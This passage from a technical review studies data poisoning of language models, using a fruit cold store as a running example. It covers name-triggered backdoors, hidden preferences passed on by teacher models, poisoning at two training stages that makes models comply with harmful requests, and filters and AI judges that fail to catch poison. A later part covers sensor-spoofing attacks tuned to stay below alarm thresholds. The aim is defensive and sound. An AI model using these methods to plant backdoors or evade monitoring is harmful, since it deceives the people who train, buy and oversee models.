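Each average uses the highest score reached during training, so a company that stopped training at another point would probably see lower scores. Mathematical solutions carried almost no bias, presumably because they leave the writer few choices. Draganov and colleagues also found that open-ended requests carried a preference better than requests with only a few reasonable answers. A cold store that buys synthetic text should therefore worry more about free-form quality reports than about worked calculations of storage times.

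The effect in Cho and colleagues' study also required a teacher that earlier training had made less safe. Text from an ordinary teacher reduced the students' bias. Even with the less safe teacher, the effect was much weaker when teacher and student came from different model families. For Mistral, the average increase in bias dropped from about 19 points to 7, and for OLMo it disappeared. Cho and colleagues didn't mix in clean text, so their results can't show how quickly it would dilute the bias.

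Many other studies vary the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, so the number of poisoned examples rises with the share. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), for instance, reports that the success rate of an attack on reasoning models rose from zero with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. This helps show how little poison can be enough, but not whether adding clean data would have made the attack less successful.

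Average accuracy can also hide the damage from poisoned data. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained models further on text with different proportions of false facts. At 100% the models' beliefs reversed completely, at 50% they changed in part, and at 10% the models seemed to resist. But the 10% result is an average over many questions, and *Layer of Truth* warns that it probably hides severe damage on a poisoned minority of them. A company that checks only the average accuracy of its quality reports could miss a model that is wrong about just one grower.

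### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added clean lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. As the number of clean lists grew to 100,000, the share of German replies to prompts mentioning Michael rose from 0% to 72%. Replies to other prompts stayed in English.

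The same number of training steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training wasn't the cause. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples, German replies peaked at 59% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned. A small image classifier showed the same effect, misreading 10% of marked digits without the extra clean images and 60% with them.

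The explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task, continuing a list, and the trigger, the name, so training can link the teacher's trait, German, to either one. Training discourages large changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up most of the example. The model therefore behaves normally in ordinary conversations, which contain no number lists. Clean examples show the same task without German, so including them in training links German to the name instead.

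Clarke and colleagues express this with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that penalises large coefficients. The fraction of the trait that appears in a conversation containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). Both are measured in equivalent numbers of clean examples, and c is much larger than a.

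With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones, with q = 0, leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed 1/16, or about 6%, however much clean data there is. The experiments also showed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 for the main model.

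The formula predicts the shape of the results better than the exact numbers. For closely matching clean data and a fixed total, it predicts a peak near an even split, but the experiment peaked at 30%. It also predicts that poison alone should never work, but 50,000 poisoned examples were enough for another model, Gemma. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis. In their language experiments, they fine-tuned two small models on data built for the purpose, so nobody yet knows how often this happens by accident.

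It could matter for the cold store because its documents have natural triggers. If all 500 of the contractor's reports concern one grower, that grower's name appears in every one. The company's own reports on other growers have the same format but lack the name, so they are the kind of clean data that strengthened the effect. Someone who tested the contractor's documents on their own might find nothing wrong.

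### Poison that arrives through the open web

Most companies start from a model that somebody else pretrained on web pages, some of which let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a posted comment would end up in training data. Of the pages sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of those survived quality filtering. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all pages where a posted comment would reach the training data, about 0.13%.

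That is roughly one page in 750, but it's about twice Wikipedia's share of the dataset they studied. They estimate that placing 250 documents would require trying between 100,000 and a million pages, which could be done with automated posting. They simulated the comments on copies of pages instead of posting them, so spam defences would lower the real share.

They also tested the effect of such text by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The data suggest that the share of poisoned text isn't all that matters for this untriggered bias, although the results from *Phantom Transfer* might suggest it is. Each model trained on about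 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the share and the model's size.

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens, approximately | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
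| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 points |

When poisoned tokens make up the same share of the training data, either 0.001% or 0.01%, the two models differ by about eight points. When the number of poisoned tokens is nearly the same, they differ by less than two points, even though the shares differ tenfold. This comparison isn't conclusive, because larger models may learn more from any given share. But it suggests that when few other documents discuss a subject, the effect of a bias, like that of a backdoor, can depend more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share.

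The lean mostly faded after clean fine-tuning. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 points of its shift, but the 709-million model kept 0.9 and the largest kept 2.6, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, survived clean training and was strongest in their largest model. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains opinions and comparisons that may counteract a lean, but nothing that contradicts a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

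### Poison at more than one stage

A company that trains a model in stages may buy each stage's data from a different supplier and test each delivery separately. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, show why separate tests can give false reassurance. They poisoned the fine-tuning examples, the human preferences used afterwards, or both, to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

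The results below are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from preferences through DPO. The fine-tuning percentages refer to examples of refusing a harmful request, and the preference percentages refer to pairs of answers.

| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoned preferences | Harmful answers after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
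| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean preference training seemed to remove the backdoor completely, but a small amount of poison at that later stage brought it back. Sanderson and colleagues say that splitting a fixed 1.5% of poison across stages works better than putting it all in one. The gain over poisoning preferences alone was only about seven points. The percentages also come from datasets of different sizes, so equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of examples, and half a per cent of the refusals was only about 22 examples.

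The stronger evidence comes from training with a reward model. Poisoning 5% of the preferences had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Poisoning both worked in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

These attacks used the same trigger at both stages. When the researchers gave each stage a different trigger, as two unconnected attackers would, the earlier poison added little to the effect of the later one. The assessor should therefore look for a supplier that contributes to both stages. If one employment agency provides both the people who write example reports and the people who compare them, the two datasets are not independent, even if each passed its own test.

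### Why tests of general quality miss a lean

A poisoned model can look healthy because a small share of poisoned data may reduce its general quality very little. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how that quality declines as the poisoned share ε grows. In the simplest case, where the error changes smoothly and is at a minimum for the clean model, poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the error grows with the square of the distance from it, so the loss of quality is proportional to ε².

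Poisoned data biases a model by shifting its parameters, so the bias usually shrinks only in proportion to the poisoned share of the data. If the company cuts that share from 1% to 0.1%, the bias becomes ten times smaller, but the loss of general quality becomes a hundred times smaller. Quality tests will therefore stop detecting any loss well before the bias is gone.

In Halder and colleagues' actual training runs, however, the loss of quality followed a power of ε that wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They reproduced such powers in a solvable model of data with many rare, extreme examples. The power depends on q⋆, which describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. It is q⋆/(q⋆ + 2) when the number of parameters keeps pace with the data, and 2 − 2/q⋆ when data is plentiful. For q⋆ = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting ε tenfold reduces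 the loss of quality by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second, compared with 100 in the smooth case.

An operator therefore can't take a result from one training run and scale it down by a fixed rule. The theory also covers only overall quality, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a model has learned a backdoor.

### Reconciling number and share

The studies differ in what the poison does, when it enters and what the clean data contains.

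| Attack | Models | Quantity of poison | Outcome | What the effect followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch | 100, 250 or 500 documents | Worked with 250 at every size, failed with 100 | Number |
| Compliance after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned | Varying numbers among 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples | Clean data made little difference | Number |
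| Harmful command after a trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, from scratch | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | 13% to 93% after clean training | Not separated |
| German after a name (Clarke and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 5,000 examples, with up to 100,000 clean ones | Rose from 0% to 72% as clean data grew | Number, plus matching clean data |
| Hidden preference, no trigger (Draganov and colleagues) | Gemma-3, fine-tuned | 2,000 of 5,000, or 4,000 of 10,000 | Equally strong | Share |
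| Social bias, no trigger (Cho and colleagues) | 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Whole dataset | Average rise of 16 to 25 points from stories | Not tested |
| Brand preference, no trigger (Graf and colleagues) | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | 3 to 21 points, mostly lost after fine-tuning in larger models | Apparently closer to number |
| Compliance, poison at two stages (Sanderson and colleagues) | Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.5% of refusals and 1% of preferences | 100%, against 0% from the earlier stage alone | Not separated |

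Most of the results in the table fit one explanation, which is that clean data dilutes poisoned data only if it shows a different response to the same kind of input. Few clean documents contain a backdoor's trigger or compare two particular companies, so adding more of them changes little. An untriggered preference carried by general writing style competes with every clean example written in another style, so the poisoned share of the data matters. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the effect. No study has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit every result. For example, backdoors planted through preference labels seemed to need about 5% of the data.

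In the cold store, the contractor could be in the same position as the one labeler who grades quinces. If only the contractor's documents discuss a certain grower, only the contractor influences what the model learns about that grower, whether the company holds 20,000 other documents or a million.

For each supplier, the assessor should record the number of documents it could insert and its share of the documents on each subject that affects a decision. If a supplier could insert a few hundred documents, the assessor should take the risk of a backdoor seriously, whatever share of the dataset they make up. For judging the risk of bias, the supplier's share of the documents on a subject is more informative than its share of the whole dataset.

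### Filters that look at one document at a time

Filters that work well against crude poisoning can miss other attacks. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a check for unusual word frequencies and an AI judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. Against the researchers' own attack, each method caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which it wrongly flagged clean data. The AI judge did this poorly even when it had a full description of the attack and its subject.

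The attack survived 11 defences, though one was a control that removed a random tenth of the data. In GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting every answer with another model cut mentions of Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier stopped one of the four attacks, but it was trained on real examples of the poison, which no defender would have in practice.

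The filters fail because no single document is bad. Each answer's wording is slightly biased, just as each biased sensor reads slightly high, and the bias is visible only across the whole collection.

Numerical data has the same problem. The cold store might train a model to predict spoilage from temperature records. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested models that predict numbers, using data on loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. They argue that when many devices come from one supplier and share a weakness, an attacker can corrupt more of them with little extra effort, and so can change each reading less.

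One common defence, TRIM, fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits and repeats. If the poisoned points lie close to the genuine ones, TRIM can discard genuine points and keep poisoned ones. In an illustrative example, it rejected several genuine points and no poisoned ones, and its prediction was less accurate than with no defence. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences tested on the linear models did more harm than good.

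BayesClean, an alternative to the older methods, uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty and judges each data point against that uncertainty. It doesn't need an estimate of how many points are false, and it improved on the older methods when the shifts were subtle and numerous. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model, and wanted to increase errors in general, so the results are a worst case for damage and only indirect evidence about a consistent bias in one direction.

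### Checks on whole datasets, finished models and origins

Comparing whole datasets works better than reading single documents. Cho and colleagues prompted a model with a statement of a suspected bias and measured how much this raised the likelihood it assigned to each document in the dataset. They compared the average increase with the averages for 20 neutral sentences of the same form, and flagged the dataset if it was more than three standard deviations above the mean for the neutral sentences.

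The method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 neutral ones. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 22%. The method caught all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of the six with a gender bias. It also requires the company to guess what the bias is. The cold store can make a reasonable list of guesses, since its growers and suppliers have the most to gain.

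Testers have to question the finished model about the specific preference they suspect. General ability tests did not reveal the poisoning in the models of Hu and colleagues or of Cho and colleagues. Draganov and colleagues asked their models simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had an AI judge decide whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model whose preference needed no trigger, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so the company needs a clean model for comparison. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. Direct questioning also did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

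For the cold store, it is most useful to test whether the model treats growers alike. The assessor can swap the growers' names in past inspection records and compare the model's reports from before and after the swap. If an unbiased model would favour each name half the time, detecting a lean of three percentage points takes about 1,100 independent pairs, which give a standard error of 1.5 points. This test covers triggers that consist of a grower's name, but it will miss any trigger that the assessor didn't think to include.

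Draganov and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues all recommend recording who or what produced each document (its provenance). None of them measured how much this helps, but it has a clear advantage over filters because it doesn't depend on the poison looking suspicious. With these records, the company can decline text from unknown AI models, limit one supplier's share of a subject, and find every affected document if a supplier later proves dishonest. Graf and colleagues also suggest treating readers' comments separately from the main text of a page.

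Provenance records should stay outside the text the model reads. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their examples, German replies fell to zero in all nine settings tested. They suggest standardising templates and source-identifying tags before mixing data from several sources, but they haven't tested this as a defence. A contractor's letterhead on all 500 reports could act as a trigger, just as a name did.

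The company can also use the records to run a better test. It can fine-tune the model twice, once with all 20,000 documents and once without the contractor's 500, and run the name-swapping test on both versions. This shows how the contractor's documents affect the model when combined with the rest of the training data, which a check of the 500 alone can't do. If the reports on one grower become more favourable only when the contractor's documents are included, the company knows which documents to examine and which supplier to question.

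## Securing sensors and the people who validate them

Air in a large hall warms and cools at a limited rate, and it cools faster when the compressors run. The cold store can therefore check its sensors against the physics of the hall as well as against one another. It has no such physical check for labelers or documents. Whether these sensor checks expose a small bias depends on how many sensors share it, the kind of alarm, and the technicians who calibrate the sensors.

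### Predicting the next reading

Engineers call the quantities that determine what a system does next its *state*. In the cold store, the state might be one temperature for the whole hall or a separate one for each zone. The usual model is

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t) + a(t)

Here x is the state, u is what the controller does (such as running a compressor), and w is unpredictable disturbances, such as an open door. The sensor readings are listed in y, v is their noise, and a is what corrupted sensors add to their readings, so it is zero for uncorrupted ones. The matrix A describes how the state carries over, B describes how the controls affect it, and C describes what each sensor measures.

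The standard way to estimate x is the *Kalman filter*. In each round it predicts the state from the model, then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + L × (reading − prediction)

The *residual* is the sensor reading minus the model's prediction. If the model predicts 3.9 °C, a sensor reads 4.1 °C and the gain L is 0.3, the residual is 0.2 °C and the new estimate is 3.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.96 °C. Engineers choose L to minimise the expected squared error, so L is large when the sensors are precise and small when the model is reliable.

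A lasting residual suggests that either the sensor or the model is wrong, but the prediction also depends on earlier readings. If the hall has only one sensor and tends to stay at whatever temperature it has reached, a constant bias of 0.5 °C shows up in the first residual and then fades. After ten rounds with a gain of 0.3, only 0.014 °C remains in the residual because the estimate has absorbed the rest. Detecting a steady bias therefore requires several sensors, or a model that ties the temperature to something else, such as the compressors' workload.

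### How many sensors can be corrupt

A system is *observable* if its sensor readings over time determine its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that, without noise, an operator can recover the state despite k corrupt sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2k sensors are removed.

The number is 2k because k corrupt sensors can hide the difference between two states that look the same to every sensor outside some group of 2k. If the first state is real, one half of the group can be corrupt and report what it would read in the second. If the second state is real, the other half can be corrupt and report what it would read in the first. Either way, the operator receives the same readings. If half or more of the sensors are corrupt, removing 2k leaves none, so recovery is impossible however good the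 model is.

If all 25 sensors measure one hall temperature, any one of them is enough to make the system observable. The condition then requires 25 − 2k to be at least 1, so k can be as high as 12, the same limit as for a median.

The condition is more useful when sensors measure different things. If no air passed between the door area and the main hall, only the door's five sensors would carry information about its temperature, and the limit there would still be two corrupt sensors. But air does move. Suppose that, after allowing for the cooling, the main hall's temperature follows

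next main temperature = 0.9 × main temperature + 0.1 × door temperature

If the main hall goes from 3.0 °C to 3.2 °C, the door area must be at (3.2 − 0.9 × 3.0)/0.1 = 5 °C. If air flows back in the same proportions, the main hall's temperature can also be calculated from the door sensors' readings. Two rounds of readings from any one sensor are then enough to determine both temperatures, and without noise the limit returns to 12.

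Detecting corrupt readings requires less sensor redundancy than correcting them. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) distinguishes three cases for a system with up to k corrupt sensors. If the system stays observable with any 2k sensors removed, only the true state fits the readings. If it stays observable with any k removed, but not with any 2k removed, a finite number of states may fit. If removing some set of k sensors makes it unobservable, infinitely many may fit. With 12 sensors reading 3 °C, 13 reading 5 °C and up to 13 corrupt, the operator knows that some sensors are wrong and that the hall is at one of those two temperatures, but not which.

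These results assume that the same sensors stay corrupt throughout. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than the estimation, so an attacker who has one will probably keep it. The argument is weaker for a technician, who may have permission to adjust ten sensors in an afternoon.

### What noise adds

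Noise can make a condition that holds in theory almost useless in practice. Calculating the door temperature involves dividing by 0.1, which magnifies errors tenfold. With noise of 0.5 °C in each reading, the result from one main-hall sensor has an error of about 6.7 °C. Averaging all 20 main-hall sensors reduces this to 1.5 °C, so in a two-round check the door sensors could still be off by a whole degree without contradicting the main-hall readings. Longer records help, but only as far as the airflow model is accurate.

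Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, show what an operator can still guarantee. For p sensors measuring a single quantity, with at most k corrupt and p at least 2k + 1, their method works as follows:

1. Run a separate Kalman filter for every group of p − k sensors.
2. For each sensor in a group, average its squared residuals over a long period.
3. Accept a group if no sensor's average exceeds P + σ² by more than a small margin, where P is the expected squared error of an honest group's estimate.
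4. Use the estimate from any accepted group.

An accepted group may contain corrupt sensors, but it must also contain at least one uncorrupted sensor, and the estimate has to agree with that sensor's readings over the whole period. With enough readings, the average squared error is almost certainly no more than slightly above that of the worst group of p − k uncorrupted sensors. No method can guarantee better, because the corrupt sensors could report only zeros and contribute no information. If five of the 25 sensors in the hall are corrupt, this unavoidable loss raises the error of one round's average only from 0.10 °C to 0.11 °C.

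There are 53,130 ways to choose 20 sensors out of 25. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), a fuller treatment by the same researchers, shortens the search by finding small sets of sensors that must include at least one compromised sensor. Each such set rules out many groups. The paper also proves that detecting a harmful attack, as opposed to correcting for it, requires only that the system stay observable when any k sensors are removed.

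The theorem guarantees that a long enough period exists but doesn't give its length. Suppose an accepted group contains 15 honest sensors and five that read 0.1 °C (0.2σ) too high. The group's average rises by 0.025 °C, leaving the biased sensors with a mean residual of 0.075 °C. That adds only about 0.006 to an average squared residual of 0.25, and the operator would need roughly 36,000 rounds to distinguish it from chance at three standard errors, or four months at one reading every five minutes. Averaging the signed residuals would take about 400 rounds, or a day and a half, because it keeps the direction of the errors, which is the main evidence of a bias and is lost in squaring.

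### Two kinds of alarm

The *chi-squared* alarm uses one round at a time. For one sensor, it calculates

z = r² / σ²

where r is the residual and σ is now its usual size, and it goes off when z exceeds a threshold α. For several sensors, the formula becomes z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ describes how the residuals vary together. Setting α at 6.63 for one sensor gives false alarms on 1% of readings, and is the same as reacting to any residual larger than 2.58σ.

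*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations. To look for readings that are too high, it keeps a running total S:

new S = max(0, S + r − K)

and goes off when S passes a threshold H, after which S returns to zero. K, the reference value, is the amount of deviation that it forgives each time. A second total looks for readings that are too low. Common settings are K = 0.5σ and H = 5σ. If the first four residuals are 1.2σ, 0.3σ, 1.5σ and 0.9σ, the total goes to 0.7σ, 0.5σ, 1.5σ and 1.9σ. None of these residuals is remarkable, but the total is already more than a third of the way to an alarm.

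A sensor that reads 1σ too high adds an average of 0.5σ to the total with each reading, so the total reaches the 5σ threshold after about ten readings. A sensor that reads 0.2σ too high lowers the total by an average of 0.3σ per reading, so the total keeps falling back to zero and reaches the threshold only after a chance run of high readings. The table compares CUSUM with an alarm that reacts to any single reading more than 3.07σ too high. With normally distributed noise, both give a false alarm about once every 930 readings.

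| How far the sensor reads high | Average wait, single-reading alarm | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 930 readings | 930 readings |
| 0.2σ | 490 | 200 |
| 0.5σ | 200 | 38 |
| 1σ | 52 | 10 |
| 2σ | 7 | 4 |

CUSUM raises alarms more often for a sensor with a 0.2σ bias than for an unbiased one, but each alarm looks like an ordinary false alarm. The operator can catch such a bias sooner by lowering the allowance K to 0.1σ and raising the alarm threshold H to about 14.5σ, which keeps the false alarm rate the same. The average time to detect a 0.2σ bias then falls to about 110 readings, but the average for a 1σ bias rises from 10 to 17.

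More sensors also mean more false alarms. If each total gives a false alarm every 930 readings, 25 sensors with two totals each give one about every 19 rounds, or every hour and a half. Staff would soon ignore the alarms. Raising H from 5σ to 8σ while keeping K at 0.5σ makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, and a 1σ bias still triggers an alarm after about 16 readings.

In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), Murguia and Ruths study a version of CUSUM that sums z, the squared measure, instead of r. They prove that the amount subtracted each time must exceed the number of sensors, because z averages exactly that number when there is no fault or attack, and the total would otherwise climb until it set off an alarm. To choose the threshold, they divide the possible totals into small intervals, calculate the chance of moving from each interval to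 every other, and work out the average time to reach an alarm. In their simulations, thresholds designed for a 2% false alarm rate produced rates between 1.8% and 2.0%.

A third approach looks for patterns in the residuals that ordinary noise wouldn't produce, instead of checking how large the residuals are. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) applies two tests to each sensor. The first ranks recent residuals by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For ℓ residuals, the sum should be near (ℓ² + ℓ)/4. With 100 residuals, a bias of 0.2σ typically moves the sum by 1.9 standard deviations, and chance alone produces a shift at least that large about one time in 20. With 400 residuals, the same bias moves it by 3.9. The second test counts how often the residuals switch between rising and falling. A constant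 bias doesn't affect that count, but a sensor that sends an invented pattern may fail the test. Neither test limits how large a false reading can be, so the paper combines them with conventional alarms.

### The largest drift that sets off no extra alarms

People usually judge alarms by whether they catch test attacks, which can be misleading. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) built a simple model of the acidity control in a room-sized water treatment plant. Combined with CUSUM, an alarm that adds up deviations over time, the model caught every attack in their first trials, including one on a pump that a single-reading alarm missed. But an attacker who knows the alarm's settings can stay just below its threshold, and the detection rate for such an attack is zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues therefore propose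 measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the system in a given time, and plotting that against the average time between false alarms. Someone choosing between two alarms can then compare the damage each allows at the same false alarm rate.

For the cold store, the operator first sets each alarm's threshold on clean records so that false alarms are tolerably rare. All three alarms in the table have the same false alarm rate. The operator then finds the largest constant residual that never sets off the alarm, which is the threshold itself for a single-reading alarm and K for CUSUM. Finally, the operator calculates how far f sensors with that residual can move the decision. If five of 25 sensors read high by b, the mean rises by 0.2b and those five sensors' residuals are 0.8b. A permitted residual of 0.5σ therefore allows b = 0.625σ, which produces an error of 0.125σ in the mean.

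| Alarm | Largest constant residual | Error in the hall's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading, threshold 3.07σ | 3.07σ | 0.38 °C |
| CUSUM, K = 0.5σ | 0.5σ | 0.06 °C |
| CUSUM, K = 0.1σ | 0.1σ | 0.01 °C |

The tolerance for a hall at 3.95 °C with an alarm at 4 °C was 0.05 °C, so only the last alarm is good enough. The figures assume that an insider who corrupts the sensors knows the prediction and can remove the sensors' noise, which few insiders could manage. They also don't cover a brief jump in the readings. A CUSUM total that starts at zero can take one reading 5.5σ too high without triggering an alarm, so the operator should keep the single-reading alarm as well.

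Murguia and Ruths made the same kind of comparison for attackers who control every sensor. In the long run, the chi-squared alarm allows an error √(α/b) times as large as their CUSUM does, where b is now the amount that CUSUM subtracts each time. They say the ratio is at least two for two sensors and false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1. In a simulated chemical reactor, with b at twice its minimum, the ratio was only 1.28. CUSUM is also harder to exploit fully, because an attacker has to know its current total, which the system doesn't send over the network.

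Adding up z over the last ℓ readings gives an alarm between these two. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to set its threshold β exactly. The paper's formula for the largest steady deviation divides √β by ℓ, but its definition of the alarm implies √(β/ℓ), so the formula makes long windows look better than they are. Using √(β/ℓ), with one sensor and 1% false alarms, the permitted deviation is 2.58σ for a single reading, 1.52σ for ten and 1.17σ for 100. It never falls below 1σ, because a sensor that replaces its noise with a constant error of 1σ has the same average square as an uncompromised sensor. A CUSUM that keeps the signs would catch that sensor in about ten readings. A person could also catch it by noticing that its residuals were always positive, since 20 readings from an uncompromised sensor would all have positive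 residuals only about once in a million times.

An alarm that never goes off can also be suspicious, because ordinary noise should trigger it occasionally. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) therefore distinguishes attacks that cause no alarms from those that keep the alarm rate normal. An operator who only counts alarms has no protection against the second kind. If 1% of readings normally exceed the threshold, an attacker can make those readings exceed it by any amount. Making one reading in 100 too high by 50 °C raises the sensor's average by 0.5 °C. Checking the size of the readings that trigger alarms, as well as their number, closes this gap.

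### What happened on real equipment

Urbina and colleagues tested their measure in three settings, including a treatment plant where a controller closed a tank's inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m. The tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so a hidden error of 0.3 m was enough to spill water. They ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. A single-reading alarm prevented overflows only at settings that caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented overflows with a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

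They also recorded more than 200 GB of network traffic from a working American water facility with over 100 controllers. CUSUM again allowed less hidden deviation. Predicting each signal from a closely correlated one as well as from its own past helped further, if the attacker had corrupted only one of the two. In simulations of a power grid's frequency, CUSUM was better except at settings so sensitive that false alarms came every few seconds.

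The physical model mattered as much as the alarm. Against attacks on the acidity sensor that were designed to stay hidden, the most detailed model kept the water out of the damaging range for over five minutes, and simpler ones did so for less than three. None could do so indefinitely. If a cold store's model leaves out door openings, its alarm thresholds must be high enough to tolerate them, so a larger sensor bias can go undetected.

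The simulations also showed that a controller that keeps adjusting until the temperature is right will eventually compensate for a false control action, such as tampering with a compressor. It can't compensate for a false temperature reading, because it relies on that reading to make its adjustments. If the reported average is 0.1 °C too high, the controller will hold the hall 0.1 °C too cold for as long as the bias lasts.

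### Learned controllers and false readings

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules. Engineers often pair it with a simple safety system that takes over near a dangerous state, but this backup may depend on the same sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies this problem for learned control of mobile phone networks and connects the 2k condition to whether the backup still works. According to the paper, estimates may get worse gradually while a safety guarantee fails all at once. In the cold store, a backup set to start extra cooling at 4.5 °C won't do so if the hall is at 4.6 °C but the sensors report 4.49 °C.

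Sometimes the controller can act safely without knowing which sensors are compromised. Suppose fruit must stay between 0 °C and 4 °C, and the readings show that it could be at either 3 °C or 5 °C. Cooling by 1.5 °C is safe either way. If it could be at either 1 °C or 6 °C, no single action works, because enough cooling to bring 6 °C into range would freeze fruit that was at 1 °C. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* gives a fast way to calculate safe actions when several states remain plausible. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the 2k condition to systems whose response isn't proportional to their inputs.

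All of this requires equations for how the plant behaves. An AI agent that acts on a text summary of the sensors doesn't automatically get any of these guarantees. The cold store can keep the estimation and alarms in ordinary software and give the agent the results and a list of the sensors in dispute.

Another check is *watermarking*, in which the operator adds small secret variations to the control commands, such as brief pauses in cooling, and checks that the readings respond. The method began with work by Mo and Sinopoli, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes it as the standard answer to false data that fits the model. Watermarking can expose a sensor that replays old data, but not one that adds 0.2 °C to its true reading, since that sensor still responds to every pause as it should.

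### What a validator can do

The theorems are stated in terms of the number of corrupt sensors, but one validator can affect many sensors at once, most simply through calibration. If one technician sets all 25 sensors in the hall against a handheld thermometer that reads 0.3 °C low, they will all read low by the same amount. Because that thermometer is their only independent source of information about the true temperature, the sensors will agree with one another, their residuals will average zero, and no alarm based on comparing them will go off.

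Sensitive alarms increase the operator's dependence on calibration. A CUSUM with K = 0.1σ can catch very small biases, but an uncompromised sensor that hangs in a warm spot and always reads 0.3 °C above the average would set it off about every 30 readings. The operator therefore has to subtract each sensor's normal offset first. Whoever records those offsets decides what counts as normal, and any bias present when they are recorded is subtracted from every later residual.

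Rejecting whole sensors can shift the average just as discarding single readings can. If sensors have lasting differences of 0.3 °C, removing the five that read coldest raises the hall's average by about 0.1 °C, twice the tolerance. Rejection also reduces redundancy. If two of the door zone's five sensors are corrupt and a validator rejects one of the other three, half of the remaining sensors are corrupt and the guarantee no longer holds.

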